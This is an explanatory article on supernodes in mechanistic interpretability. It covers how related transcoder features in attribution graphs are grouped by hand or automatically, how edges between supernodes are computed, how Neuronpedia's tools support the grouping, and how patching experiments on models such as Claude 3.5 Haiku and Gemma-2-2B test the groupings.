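# Supernodes: grouping related features in attribution graphs

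## What is a supernode, and why are features merged into one?

A supernode is a group of related features that a researcher merges and treats as one unit when reading an attribution graph, which maps the steps a language model took to produce one output. Anthropic researchers introduced the practice in March 2025 in two companion papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, mostly using a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The boxes in both papers' simplified diagrams are mostly supernodes, so an arrow between two boxes usually represents many connections between features.

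### Features and transcoders

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments, special characters) and predicts the next one. Each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at a single position using many simple units called neurons.

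Neurons make poor units for explaining a model's output because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons. Researchers get around this by training a second network whose units, called features, are active on few inputs and often match a concept that people can name.

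A transcoder is a network of this kind built for MLP layers. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output, with only a few features active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

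$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where JumpReLU is a function that gives zero until its input passes a threshold. The reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity that keeps the features sparse. The largest CLTs had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

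Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that only imperfectly reproduces the original. The largest version for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token about half the time, on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. For a single prompt, the researchers correct the mismatch by adding an error term at each position and layer, equal to the transcoder's error there. They also freeze the attention patterns, so each attention head draws on the same positions, with the same strengths, as it did when the original model processed the prompt. The adjusted model's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, though the two models may compute it differently.

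### The attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how this adjusted model processes one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the few most likely output tokens. A feature node is one feature at one token position, so a feature that is active on three tokens appears as three nodes.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

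$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight from the source to the target, summed over every path between them that does not pass through another MLP layer. For example, a source with activation 5 and a weight of 0.02 would add 0.1 to its target. Because attention and the normalisation factors are frozen, everything between two features is linear, and a feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold.

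Most of this logic predates the Anthropic papers. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky and colleagues traced a feature back to the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to it, then did the same for each of those. Ameisen and colleagues extended the approach to cross-layer transcoders and added the error nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it beyond text. It defines edges in the same way, as activation times linear weight, and relies on human experts to derive a final circuit from the graph.

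Because attention patterns are frozen, the original graphs, which gave rise to supernodes, show what information attention carried from one token to another but not why the attention heads attended to those tokens. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a way to add some of that information.

Attribution graphs are also very large. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. The procedure replaces each edge weight with its absolute value and rescales each node's input weights to sum to 1, which gives a matrix $A$. The sum $A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$ then gives each node's influence on every other node along paths of all lengths, including its influence on the output. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for roughly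 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for roughly 98% of the influence in the remaining graph.

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Harsher pruning lowers the graph's completeness score, which is the share of inputs to its nodes that comes from explained nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. For one short acronym prompt, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. A looser threshold left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, while cutting the graph to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58.

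Merging is a different way to make the graph smaller. It keeps the nodes but gives the reader fewer things to think about.

### Three features for one word

The standard illustration is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three of the features active on the token "Digital" respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. These differences show up over a large body of text, and they might matter a great deal to someone studying how the model handles capital letters. On this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D. All three features have positive edges to the same set of later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one supernode, "Digital".

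Grouping makes a graph much easier to read, as the interactive graph published with *Circuit Tracing* shows. One late feature in the graph promotes tokens such as "DA", and the interface lists 35 inputs to it. The three "Digital" features, all from layer 1, rank first, tenth and eighteenth on that list, with weights of 0.098, 0.045 and 0.017. Four "Analytics" features are also scattered through the list, along with error terms and various features related to the start of acronyms. No single entry looks decisive, but the "Digital" features add up to 0.16 and the "Analytics" features to about 0.25, which makes it fairly plain where the "DA" comes from.

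The same list has another feature from layer 9, labeled "Digital in compound nouns", with a weight of 0.016. It is not in the "Digital" group, although its weight is almost the same as that of the group's weakest member, so someone had to decide where the group ends.

Merging features in this way across the whole graph leaves a diagram with about ten boxes. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote a box for saying the first letter of that word in the right place. These boxes feed "say DA_" and "say DAG", and finally the output. The boxes hold different numbers of features, such as six in "say D_" and one in "say _A". The word "National" has hardly any influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

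### Why similar features are so common

Supernodes are needed because a graph usually contains several features that seem to do nearly the same job, rather than exactly one feature per concept. This happens for at least two reasons.

One reason to merge features is feature splitting, the tendency of a learned dictionary to divide a concept more finely than an analyst would like. *Circuit Tracing* examined this using twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve, as a true "say during" feature would be. Across five transcoders, ranging from 300,000 features to 30 million, the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. One feature in the smallest transcoder was active on six of the prompts, while almost half of the "during" features in the largest were active on just one.

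These results cover one word and twelve prompts, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the trend is a problem. Researchers want larger transcoders because they capture more of the model's computation, and larger transcoders split concepts into narrower features. A smaller transcoder would give broader features and leave more of the model unexplained. Each narrow feature may well be interpretable, perhaps as a particular kind of context in which "during" comes next, but that is more detail than someone asking why the model said "during" wants.

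Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that supernodes are a workaround here, calling them a "not-very-principled abstraction". They think the real solution is probably a hierarchical dictionary, in which a general "say during" feature could exist alongside its more specific versions. They cite "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders, which were designed with a similar aim, as one attempt. Until such a dictionary works well enough, someone has to reconstruct the general concept from specific features for each prompt, because different features may be active each time.

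The "Digital" features all sit in the same layer, and splitting explains them well enough. Features can also resemble each other because the same concept recurs across layers. For example, the researchers built a graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark, using per-layer transcoders, each of which reconstructs only its own MLP layer. They found a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next.

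A plausible reason for this repetition is that in many models the residual stream grows exponentially in size from the first layer to the last, so anything an early layer wrote becomes relatively faint unless later layers keep amplifying it. A per-layer transcoder needs a separate feature for each round of amplification, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can cover them all with a single feature that writes to every later layer. In the CLT graph for the same prompt, the Copenhagen chain collapses into features in layer 1, and the average path from input to output falls from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

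So the choice of transcoder affects how much grouping is left to do. The Copenhagen chain is an obvious candidate for a supernode in a per-layer graph, whereas training a cross-layer transcoder already does most of that merging. This is convenient, but it can hide interactions between features. The per-layer graph also shows the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which features for the city and the country reinforce each other through the following layers. If the original model really works that way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism, because it shows none of these interactions.

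Under both explanations, a single feature often contributes only part of a step in the computation, and a supernode is an attempt to capture the whole step.

### The definition, and the edges between supernodes

A supernode is a set of nodes from one attribution graph. Each feature node is a (feature, position) pair, so a supernode can contain the same feature at more than one token, as well as features from different layers. Supernodes are not components of the language model or the transcoder, and training does not produce them. The three "Digital" features form a supernode in the graph for the acronym prompt, but they may not belong together in other graphs.

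Later papers use the word a little more broadly. *ADAG* (2026), which describes a method for automating the grouping, applies it to features that play a similar role across a dataset of examples, not just on one prompt. It also assigns every feature in a circuit to exactly one supernode. A grouping can also leave some features out. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated pipeline processed 100 graphs for prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Burlington is". The graphs had about 45 transcoder features each, and the pipeline placed about 27 of them in supernodes. On graphs made of raw MLP neurons, it grouped only 32 out of 148, which suggests that many neurons don't fit under a clean concept.

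After merging, the diagram needs edges between groups. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge from a source supernode $S$ to a target supernode $T$ as

$$E(S \to T) = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

where $f_t$ stands for a quantity they call frac_external. The inner sum takes one target node and adds up its input from all the members of the source group. The outer part averages these totals over the target nodes, giving more weight to nodes with a high $f_t$.

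$A'$ is probably the matrix used for pruning, or something close to it, in which each node's inputs sum to 1. In that case, $A'_{t,s}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. frac_external seems to be the fraction of a node's input that comes from outside its own supernode. Both readings are inferences from the names and from how the formula behaves.

Take an invented case with two target nodes. The first has a frac_external of 0.8 and gets 0.4 of its input from the source group. The second has a frac_external of 0.5 and gets 0.1. The edge is then

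$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.5} = \frac{0.32 + 0.05}{1.3} \approx 0.28$$

The plain mean of 0.4 and 0.1 is 0.25. The weighted mean is higher because the first node depends more on the rest of the graph and so gets more weight.

The Copenhagen chain shows why this weighting might be useful. Suppose a researcher merges all the Copenhagen features of the per-layer graph into one supernode. The first feature in the chain gets its input from the token "Copenhagen", while the later ones get most of theirs from earlier Copenhagen features. In a plain average, those later features would shrink the edge from the token towards zero, even though the token started the chain. Weighting by external input makes the first feature count most, so the edge stays strong.

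The formula adds over sources but averages over targets. If the entries of $A'$ are never negative, adding a contributing feature to the source group can only strengthen the edge. Adding a weakly connected feature to the target group usually weakens it. The thickness of an arrow in a supernode diagram therefore depends partly on the model's computation and partly on how the researcher grouped the features. If $A'$ contains only absolute values, as the pruning matrix does, the edge weight gives the strength of a connection but not its sign, so a reader has to check the original edges to find out whether one group promotes or suppresses another.

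## How are the groups chosen by hand and built in Neuronpedia?

The arrows in a supernode diagram depend partly on how the features are grouped. Anthropic's researchers grouped them by hand. They read the features one at a time, labeled them, decided which properties mattered for the claim they were making, and merged the features that shared those properties. In practice, these steps overlap.

### Reading and labeling features

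The main evidence about a feature is a set of text snippets in which it is active. Ameisen and colleagues took snippets from public datasets, including those that activate the feature most strongly and a range of weaker ones, and highlighted each token according to the feature's activation there. They also listed the output tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses, which tend to be more informative for features in late layers. The graph also shows which nodes feed into the feature and which nodes it feeds.

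Features near either end of the model are the easiest to label. Many early features respond to one word or a few closely related words. Many late features promote one word or a few, so they get labels like "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labeling them may require all of this evidence. The researchers sometimes started from a label written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

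Human labels can be wrong too. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features are active because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Going by text snippets alone, the researchers mistook a feature of this kind for one that represents a sum ending in 5, because of what came next in the snippets. Such mistakes are unusually easy to catch in addition, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. Most topics have no complete set of cases to check. Still, Ameisen and colleagues found that imperfect labels let them see a lot of structure in the graphs.

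### Deciding what to merge

Ameisen and colleagues used different criteria to group features into supernodes, depending on "the facet which is important for the claim" they were making about the mechanism. They sometimes grouped features that are active in similar contexts. In other cases they grouped features by the input tokens they respond to, the output tokens they promote, or the similarity of their incoming and outgoing edges. They also generally preferred the members of a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

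The 18-layer model's graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows why the sign matters. The model completes this prompt with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Features about sport in general promote "basketball", "football" and other sports, while features about basketball promote "basketball" and suppress "football". Grouping them all by context alone into one box labeled "sports" would hide this difference, because a single arrow from the box to "football" can't show both effects.

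The preference for members that promote each other is less strict. Edges only run from earlier layers to later ones, so two features in the same layer can't promote each other. The three "Digital" features in the acronym graph are all in layer 1, but Ameisen and colleagues still merge them because they feed the same later nodes.

Sometimes the criteria lead to different groups for the same features. In the addition example, the "6 + 9" features and the "sum ends in 5" features both directly promote answers ending in 5, so they belong together based on their output effects. They also fit both preferences, because the "6 + 9" features promote the "sum ends in 5" features and both push the answer the same way. But their inputs differ, because the "6 + 9" features depend on the last digits of the two numbers, whereas the "sum ends in 5" features can also get their input from other pairs, such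 as 7 + 8.

Ameisen and colleagues keep the two sets apart because they claim that the model looks up the last digit in one step and puts the sum together in a later one. Merging the sets would remove the step that the diagram is meant to explain. A researcher who only wanted to know which features push the answer towards a final 5 could reasonably merge them.

The shared facet can be quite loose. On the Michael Jordan prompt, the researchers made one supernode out of features sensitive to "Michael", a layer-1 feature that already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and features with several unrelated meanings. One feature in the group activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan.

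The word "synergy" isn't in the prompt, so the feature is presumably active here because of Jordan. A feature for other celebrities may also belong in the group because it carries something Jordan has in common with them, such as being famous. But the label "Michael Jordan" then describes what the group does on one prompt, not what its members mean in general. Ameisen and colleagues also think a complex set of mechanisms builds up the information about Jordan at that token, and the diagram shows all of it as one box at the start of the path to "basketball".

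### From features to a diagram: the Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues go through the whole process for one of Haiku's answers. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model infers that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or takes a shortcut, such as recalling a memorised answer. That question largely decides which facets matter. Features about the city have to be separate from features about the state so that the diagram can show a step from one to the other.

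After computing the graph, the researchers read the features' text examples and sorted the features into groups. "Capital" and "say a capital" are separate groups because their features have different roles, even though they concern the same topic. The "capital" features represent something in the prompt, while the "say a capital" features push the output towards the name of a capital city. "Texas" and "say Austin" differ in the same way, since only "say Austin" is defined by the word it promotes.

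With the first groups in place, they looked at the edges between them. The "capital" group promotes "say a capital", which in turn promotes "say Austin", so they drew an arrow for each connection. They then labeled more features and formed more groups until they could summarise the graph in one diagram. It has two main routes that meet at the answer:

- "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin"
- "capital" → "say a capital" → "say Austin"

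They also found evidence of a shortcut that skips the Texas step, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with something more direct.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the results of any interventions. Otherwise they could have kept moving features between groups until an experiment worked. They also repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and got a matching diagram, with "Oakland", "California" and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding places. This is some evidence that the division into city, state and answer isn't specific to one prompt, although the same researchers made both diagrams with the same question in mind.

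### Building groups in circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Anthropic doesn't release Haiku's weights, so outsiders could explore the published graphs but not make new ones. On 29 May 2025 the company released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes attribution graphs for models with public weights. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in Anthropic's fellowship program. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Decode Research integrated it with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, where people can use it without writing code.

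A user types in a prompt and gets a graph a few seconds later. The library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). The user then chooses how much of the influence on the output to keep when pruning. The interface shows the pruned graph. When the user clicks a node, it also shows the node's strongest connections, along with the feature's text examples and the tokens it promotes. A separate pane shows the subgraph, which contains only the nodes the user has picked.

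The user adds a node to the subgraph by pinning it with Ctrl-click, or Cmd-click on a Mac. Holding G and clicking nodes merges them into a supernode, and clicking the label below the supernode lets the user rename it. Holding G and clicking the "x" beside a supernode splits it up. These controls are listed on the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0, a Python package built from a fork of the original code.

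Neuronpedia also provides automatic labels, which save time but need checking. For example, an older labeling method described one feature in layer 21 of the transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as a mix of locations, political words and code. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that a newer method, which also gives the labeling model the tokens that a feature promotes, labeled the same feature "cities". In Neuronpedia's public graph for the Dallas prompt, this feature belongs to a group named "capital cities / say a capital city". The group's name is narrower than the automatic label, presumably because capitals were what mattered on this prompt.

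Grouping nodes changes the display but not the underlying graph, so anyone who disagrees with a grouping can undo it. The file format in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* has one list for nodes and another for links, and it stores supernodes in a separate block with the pinned nodes and other display settings.

The same settings fit into a web link, so people can share a subgraph by copying the address. The link lists each supernode's name, followed by the codes of its nodes. For example, `6_4012_7` stands for feature 4012 of layer 6 at token position 7. Another researcher can open the link and regroup the nodes, or extract the codes and intervene on those features in Python. Neuronpedia also accepts graphs made with other code or for other models, as long as the file follows the format. Early uploads included a GPT-2 Small graph from researchers at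 the company Goodfire.

Neuronpedia added steering to its graph interface in August 2025. Users can now change the activation of a single node or a whole supernode and see how the model's output changes (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). They can also steer with a feature that isn't in the graph, choosing its position and strength. Because users can experiment on a supernode as a unit, any mistake in the grouping carries over into the experiment.

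Neuronpedia originally generated graphs only for Gemma-2-2B. It added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, at first with a limit of 64 tokens and no steering. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 models followed in January 2026. The library supports a wider range of models, and its PyPI page lists transcoders for Llama-3.2 (1B), Qwen-3 models from 0.6B to 14B parameters, Gemma-3 models from 270M to 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20B). The page mentions steering on Neuronpedia only for Gemma-2-2B.

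In April 2026 Neuronpedia added nodes for attention, which the original graphs treat as fixed. The nodes come from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University that extended circuit tracing to replace both attention and MLP layers with interpretable features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced these graphs for one model, Qwen3-1.7B. Attention nodes appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle shows the features, and pairs of features, that contributed most to the attention from one position to another. This still seems to be the tool's latest major update, since Neuronpedia's home page still showed the date April 2026 next to it in late November 2026.

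### The public Dallas graph

The public Dallas graph is for the same prompt on Gemma-2-2B. The link that Hanna and colleagues give opens the graph with 22 feature nodes pinned to the subgraph, along with the prompt tokens "capital", "state" and "Dallas" and one output node. Nineteen of the feature nodes are in five named supernodes.

| Supernode | Feature nodes | Layers | Token position |
|---|---|---|---|
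| capital | 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | 0, 6 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | 18, 19 | "is" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | 7, 16, 17, 21 | "is" |

The "Texas" group spans most of the model's 26 layers. As with the Copenhagen chain, this is expected with per-layer transcoders, the type that Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page lists for this graph. The preposition group's name is slightly odd, since "is" is not a preposition. The name probably comes from the text examples, and the relevant property here is that a place name comes next.

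*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) describes the graph as 21 features in five supernodes. The linked graph has 21 different features, but one appears at two tokens, making 22 nodes, and three of those nodes are outside the groups. The repeated feature, from layer 20, is in the "Texas" group at the token "Dallas" but is ungrouped at "is". Hanna and colleagues grouped both nodes in a similar case. In their graph for the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", a layer-21 feature is active at both "Jordan" and "al", and both nodes are in the "basketball" group. Either choice can be sensible, depending on whether the diagram needs to show information moving from one token to another.

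Unlike the graph for Haiku, this one has no supernode called "Dallas" or "say Austin", though it includes the Dallas token and a group for "state". The two graphs come from different models, transcoders and annotators, so their different supernodes aren't good evidence that the models reason differently.

Birardi and Paulo report a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30 for this subgraph. In both scores, any node left out of the subgraph counts as unexplained. Completeness is the weighted share of the nodes' inputs that comes from explained nodes. Replacement is the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes only through explained nodes.

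A simple chain shows why replacement is usually lower. Suppose a token feeds feature A, A feeds feature B, and B feeds the output. If A, B and the output each get 80% of their input from the previous node in the chain and the rest from unexplained nodes, completeness is 0.8. Replacement is only

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51$$

because the unexplained share adds up at every step. With 70% at each step, the scores would be 0.70 and 0.34, close to those of the Dallas graph.

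A replacement score of 0.30 means that most of the influence on the output enters through something outside the subgraph. That can be acceptable in a diagram meant to show one mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how sufficient their own subgraphs were, because the subgraphs often leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as those indicating that the prompt is a math problem.

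Neither score measures whether a group is coherent. Swapping the "Texas" and "capital" features at random, or merging all 19 grouped nodes into one box, would leave the scores at 0.70 and 0.30, because they depend only on which nodes are in the subgraph. Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure how coherent their supernodes were either, and left readers to check that the groupings are sensible.

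## What does intervening on a supernode show?

Completeness and replacement scores describe the attribution graph, which itself describes a stand-in for the language model. To test whether the original model works the way a supernode diagram suggests, researchers change the activations of all the features in a supernode while the original model runs, then observe the effect on the other supernodes and the output.

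### Why the graph is only a hypothesis

The adjusted replacement model may reach the original model's output by different steps. Olah (2025) gives a very small example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. Olah trained a transcoder to copy this network on data in which one input kept recurring. The transcoder learned a feature that detected that whole input and produced the right answer for it, although the original network had not memorised the input.

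Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also hide real intermediate steps, as they may have done with Copenhagen and Denmark. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced its outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. A graph made from that CLT would go straight from the inputs to the answer and miss the step in between. Training encourages this shortcut because the sparsity penalty increases less when an active feature writes to one more layer than when another feature becomes active.

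The same researchers found signs of this in Gemma-2-2B. In graphs from a public CLT, nearly all the contributions to the top output token came from features in layers 0 and 1, while with per-layer transcoders they came fairly evenly from all layers. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the model's true circuits, but it means that a path such as "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin", or its absence, needs testing on the original model.

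### How constrained patching works

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Multiply the activation of every feature in the supernode by a factor $M$.
3. Work out how this changes the MLP output at each layer up to a chosen intervention layer, and hold the MLP outputs at those values.
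4. Let the later MLP layers respond, with the attention patterns still fixed.

Let $S$ be the supernode, $a_s$ the original activation of feature $s$, and $d_s^{\ell}$ the vector through which it writes to layer $\ell$. At the features' token positions, the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ then becomes

$$y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\sum_{s \in S} a_s\, d_s^{\ell}$$

A factor of 0 removes the group's contribution, 2 doubles it, and −1 reverses it, which is equivalent to subtracting it twice. Ameisen and colleagues often used negative factors because setting features to zero wasn't enough to change the model's answer. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

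Holding the MLP outputs fixed prevents double counting. If the researchers instead added the change at every layer as the model ran, the change at layer 2 could already alter what layer 3 computes, and they would then add the feature's layer-3 contribution on top. But holding the outputs fixed also prevents anything inside the fixed range from responding to the change. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups in layer 13 and beyond, so extending the range over those layers should hide much of their effect.

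### From Austin to Sacramento

Lindsey and colleagues used constrained patching on the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unaffected. These results match the two routes in the diagram, whereas general damage to the model would be more likely to weaken both.

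The model's outputs also changed in sensible ways. It named other state capitals when "Dallas" was inhibited, and gave completions that weren't capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited.

The researchers then tried to change the answer to a specific alternative. On the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland graph. The model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence for a Texas step than inhibition alone, because many disruptions could stop the model from answering "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the substituted state. Some other swaps, in which the new features didn't represent a US state, required stronger activation.

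Interventions can also test at which token a group acts. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", can be active on the line break before the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" features made the line end in the chosen word 70% of the time.

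### Why group size matters

The acronym graph shows that groups are hard to compare. At a factor of −1, inhibiting the features for each word in the name suppressed the features for its first letter, and inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". But inhibiting "say _A" at −1 had only a minor effect on the output, and a clear effect required a factor of −5.

Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to size, since "say _A" has one feature and "say D_" has six. The "say _A" supernode also acts indirectly, through "say DA_".

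The formula above shows how much a group's size can affect the result of patching it. Suppose every feature contributes the same amount, $c$, to some later feature. Patching six features at −1 changes their total contribution by $-2 \times 6c = -12c$. Patching one feature at −1 changes its contribution by only $-2c$, and even patching it at −5 changes it by $-6c$, half the change for the group of six at −1. Real features contribute unequal amounts, but a weak effect at −1 still doesn't show that a group is unimportant. The group may only be small, and its size depends partly on which features the researcher chose to include.

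Very strong interventions are harder to interpret. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues activated the synonym features at six times their level on a real synonym prompt, a strength they describe as unnatural. The switch shows that the features can produce synonyms, but it is weaker evidence of how the model behaves at normal activations.

### What the tests leave open

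Some of the successes are guaranteed. With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on another feature inside the patched range has to match the graph, because both come from the same linear calculation. If "Dallas" has a direct edge to a "Texas" feature in that range, inhibiting "Dallas" must weaken the "Texas" feature. The informative results come after the intervention layer, where mechanisms missing from the graph could overwhelm the predicted effect, or an indirect step in the graph might not exist in the original model.

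Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect, which favours a positive result. They mostly checked only the direction of a group's effects, although the graph makes much finer predictions. The addition example suggests that some of those predictions would fail. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

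They did run more systematic checks on individual features. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. They also made the same changes in the adjusted replacement model and the original. The effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore seem fairly reliable over short distances and less so for long chains.

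Lindsey and colleagues fix their groups in advance and treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, because outputs are easy to interpret and the method doesn't guarantee that they will change. For example, the output "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than a drop in the "Texas" supernode. These practices address the worries about regrouping and automatic success well, but choosing the most favourable layer could still exaggerate an effect on the output. Controls would also help, by showing how often other sets of features would have had the same effect.

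### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo ran such controls with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. They formed supernodes automatically using probe prompting. In this method, a language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them, called probes. For the Dallas prompt, one probe is "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

The program then measures each feature's activation on every probe and summarises the results in a "Cross-Prompt Activation Signature". The signature records, for example, how often the feature peaks on the same token and whether it peaks on content words or on function words such as "is" and "the". Fixed thresholds turn the signature into one of four roles:

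- **Semantic-dictionary:** the feature peaks on the same token in at least 80% of the probes.
- **Say-X:** it peaks on function words and sits in layer 7 or later. Its name comes from a nearby content word that it seems to promote.
- **Relationship:** it is active diffusely across the prompt.
- **Semantic-concept:** it peaks on several related content words.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. One feature peaked across the probes on various function words just before "capital", so it went into the "Say (capital)" supernode, although on the Dallas prompt it looked like a detector for "is". In the Dallas graph, the program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The resulting subgraph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, both higher than those of the much smaller hand-made subgraph.

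To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. They multiplied the source features by −2 and amplified the target features by a default factor of 20. They let attention change in response, which guaranteed fewer effects than constrained patching does. Each swap could use one or more of the city, state and capital groups, giving seven variants. If a swap failed, they searched for a better amplification factor.

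### The Dallas comparison

Each of the other 49 states served as a source, with Dallas as the target. A state counted as a success if at least one variant changed the model's answer to Austin.

| Target features | Successful source states | Success rate per variant | Mean features amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 30.1% | 96.5 |
| Hand-made groups | 38 of 49 | 26.2% | 4.0 |
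| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 12.2% | 100 |
| Hand-picked features, shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 0% | 3.4 |

The hand-made groups come from the public Dallas graph. None existed for the other states, so this condition still used automatic groups on the source side. The comparison is between two ways of choosing what to amplify, not between a fully manual method and a fully automatic one.

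Counting the best variant also exaggerates the gap. The labeled groups had seven tries per state, while the most influential features were tested as a single set with only the strength search. Per variant, the automatic groups lead by about 30% to 12%, instead of 40 to 6.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Birardi and Paulo also used the automatic labels to split the influential features into variants. Splitting the top 200 this way raised their success rate from 2% of the states to 82%, the same as for the automatic groups. Choosing which features to amplify together evidently made a big difference, although the extra attempts must have helped too.

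The main text describes the condition that scored 0 as random features, but according to the appendix, it used the same hand-picked features with their group labels shuffled. This is a more interesting control than random features because all the features were relevant to the prompt, and each run amplified about as many as with the original labels. They were presumably just the wrong ones for the task.

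### Four kinds of facts

Birardi and Paulo also tested swaps between state capitals, book authors, company founders and painters' first names. The table gives success rates, with the random and influence-matched controls in the last two columns.

| Domain | Swaps | Groups, best variant | Groups, default settings | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
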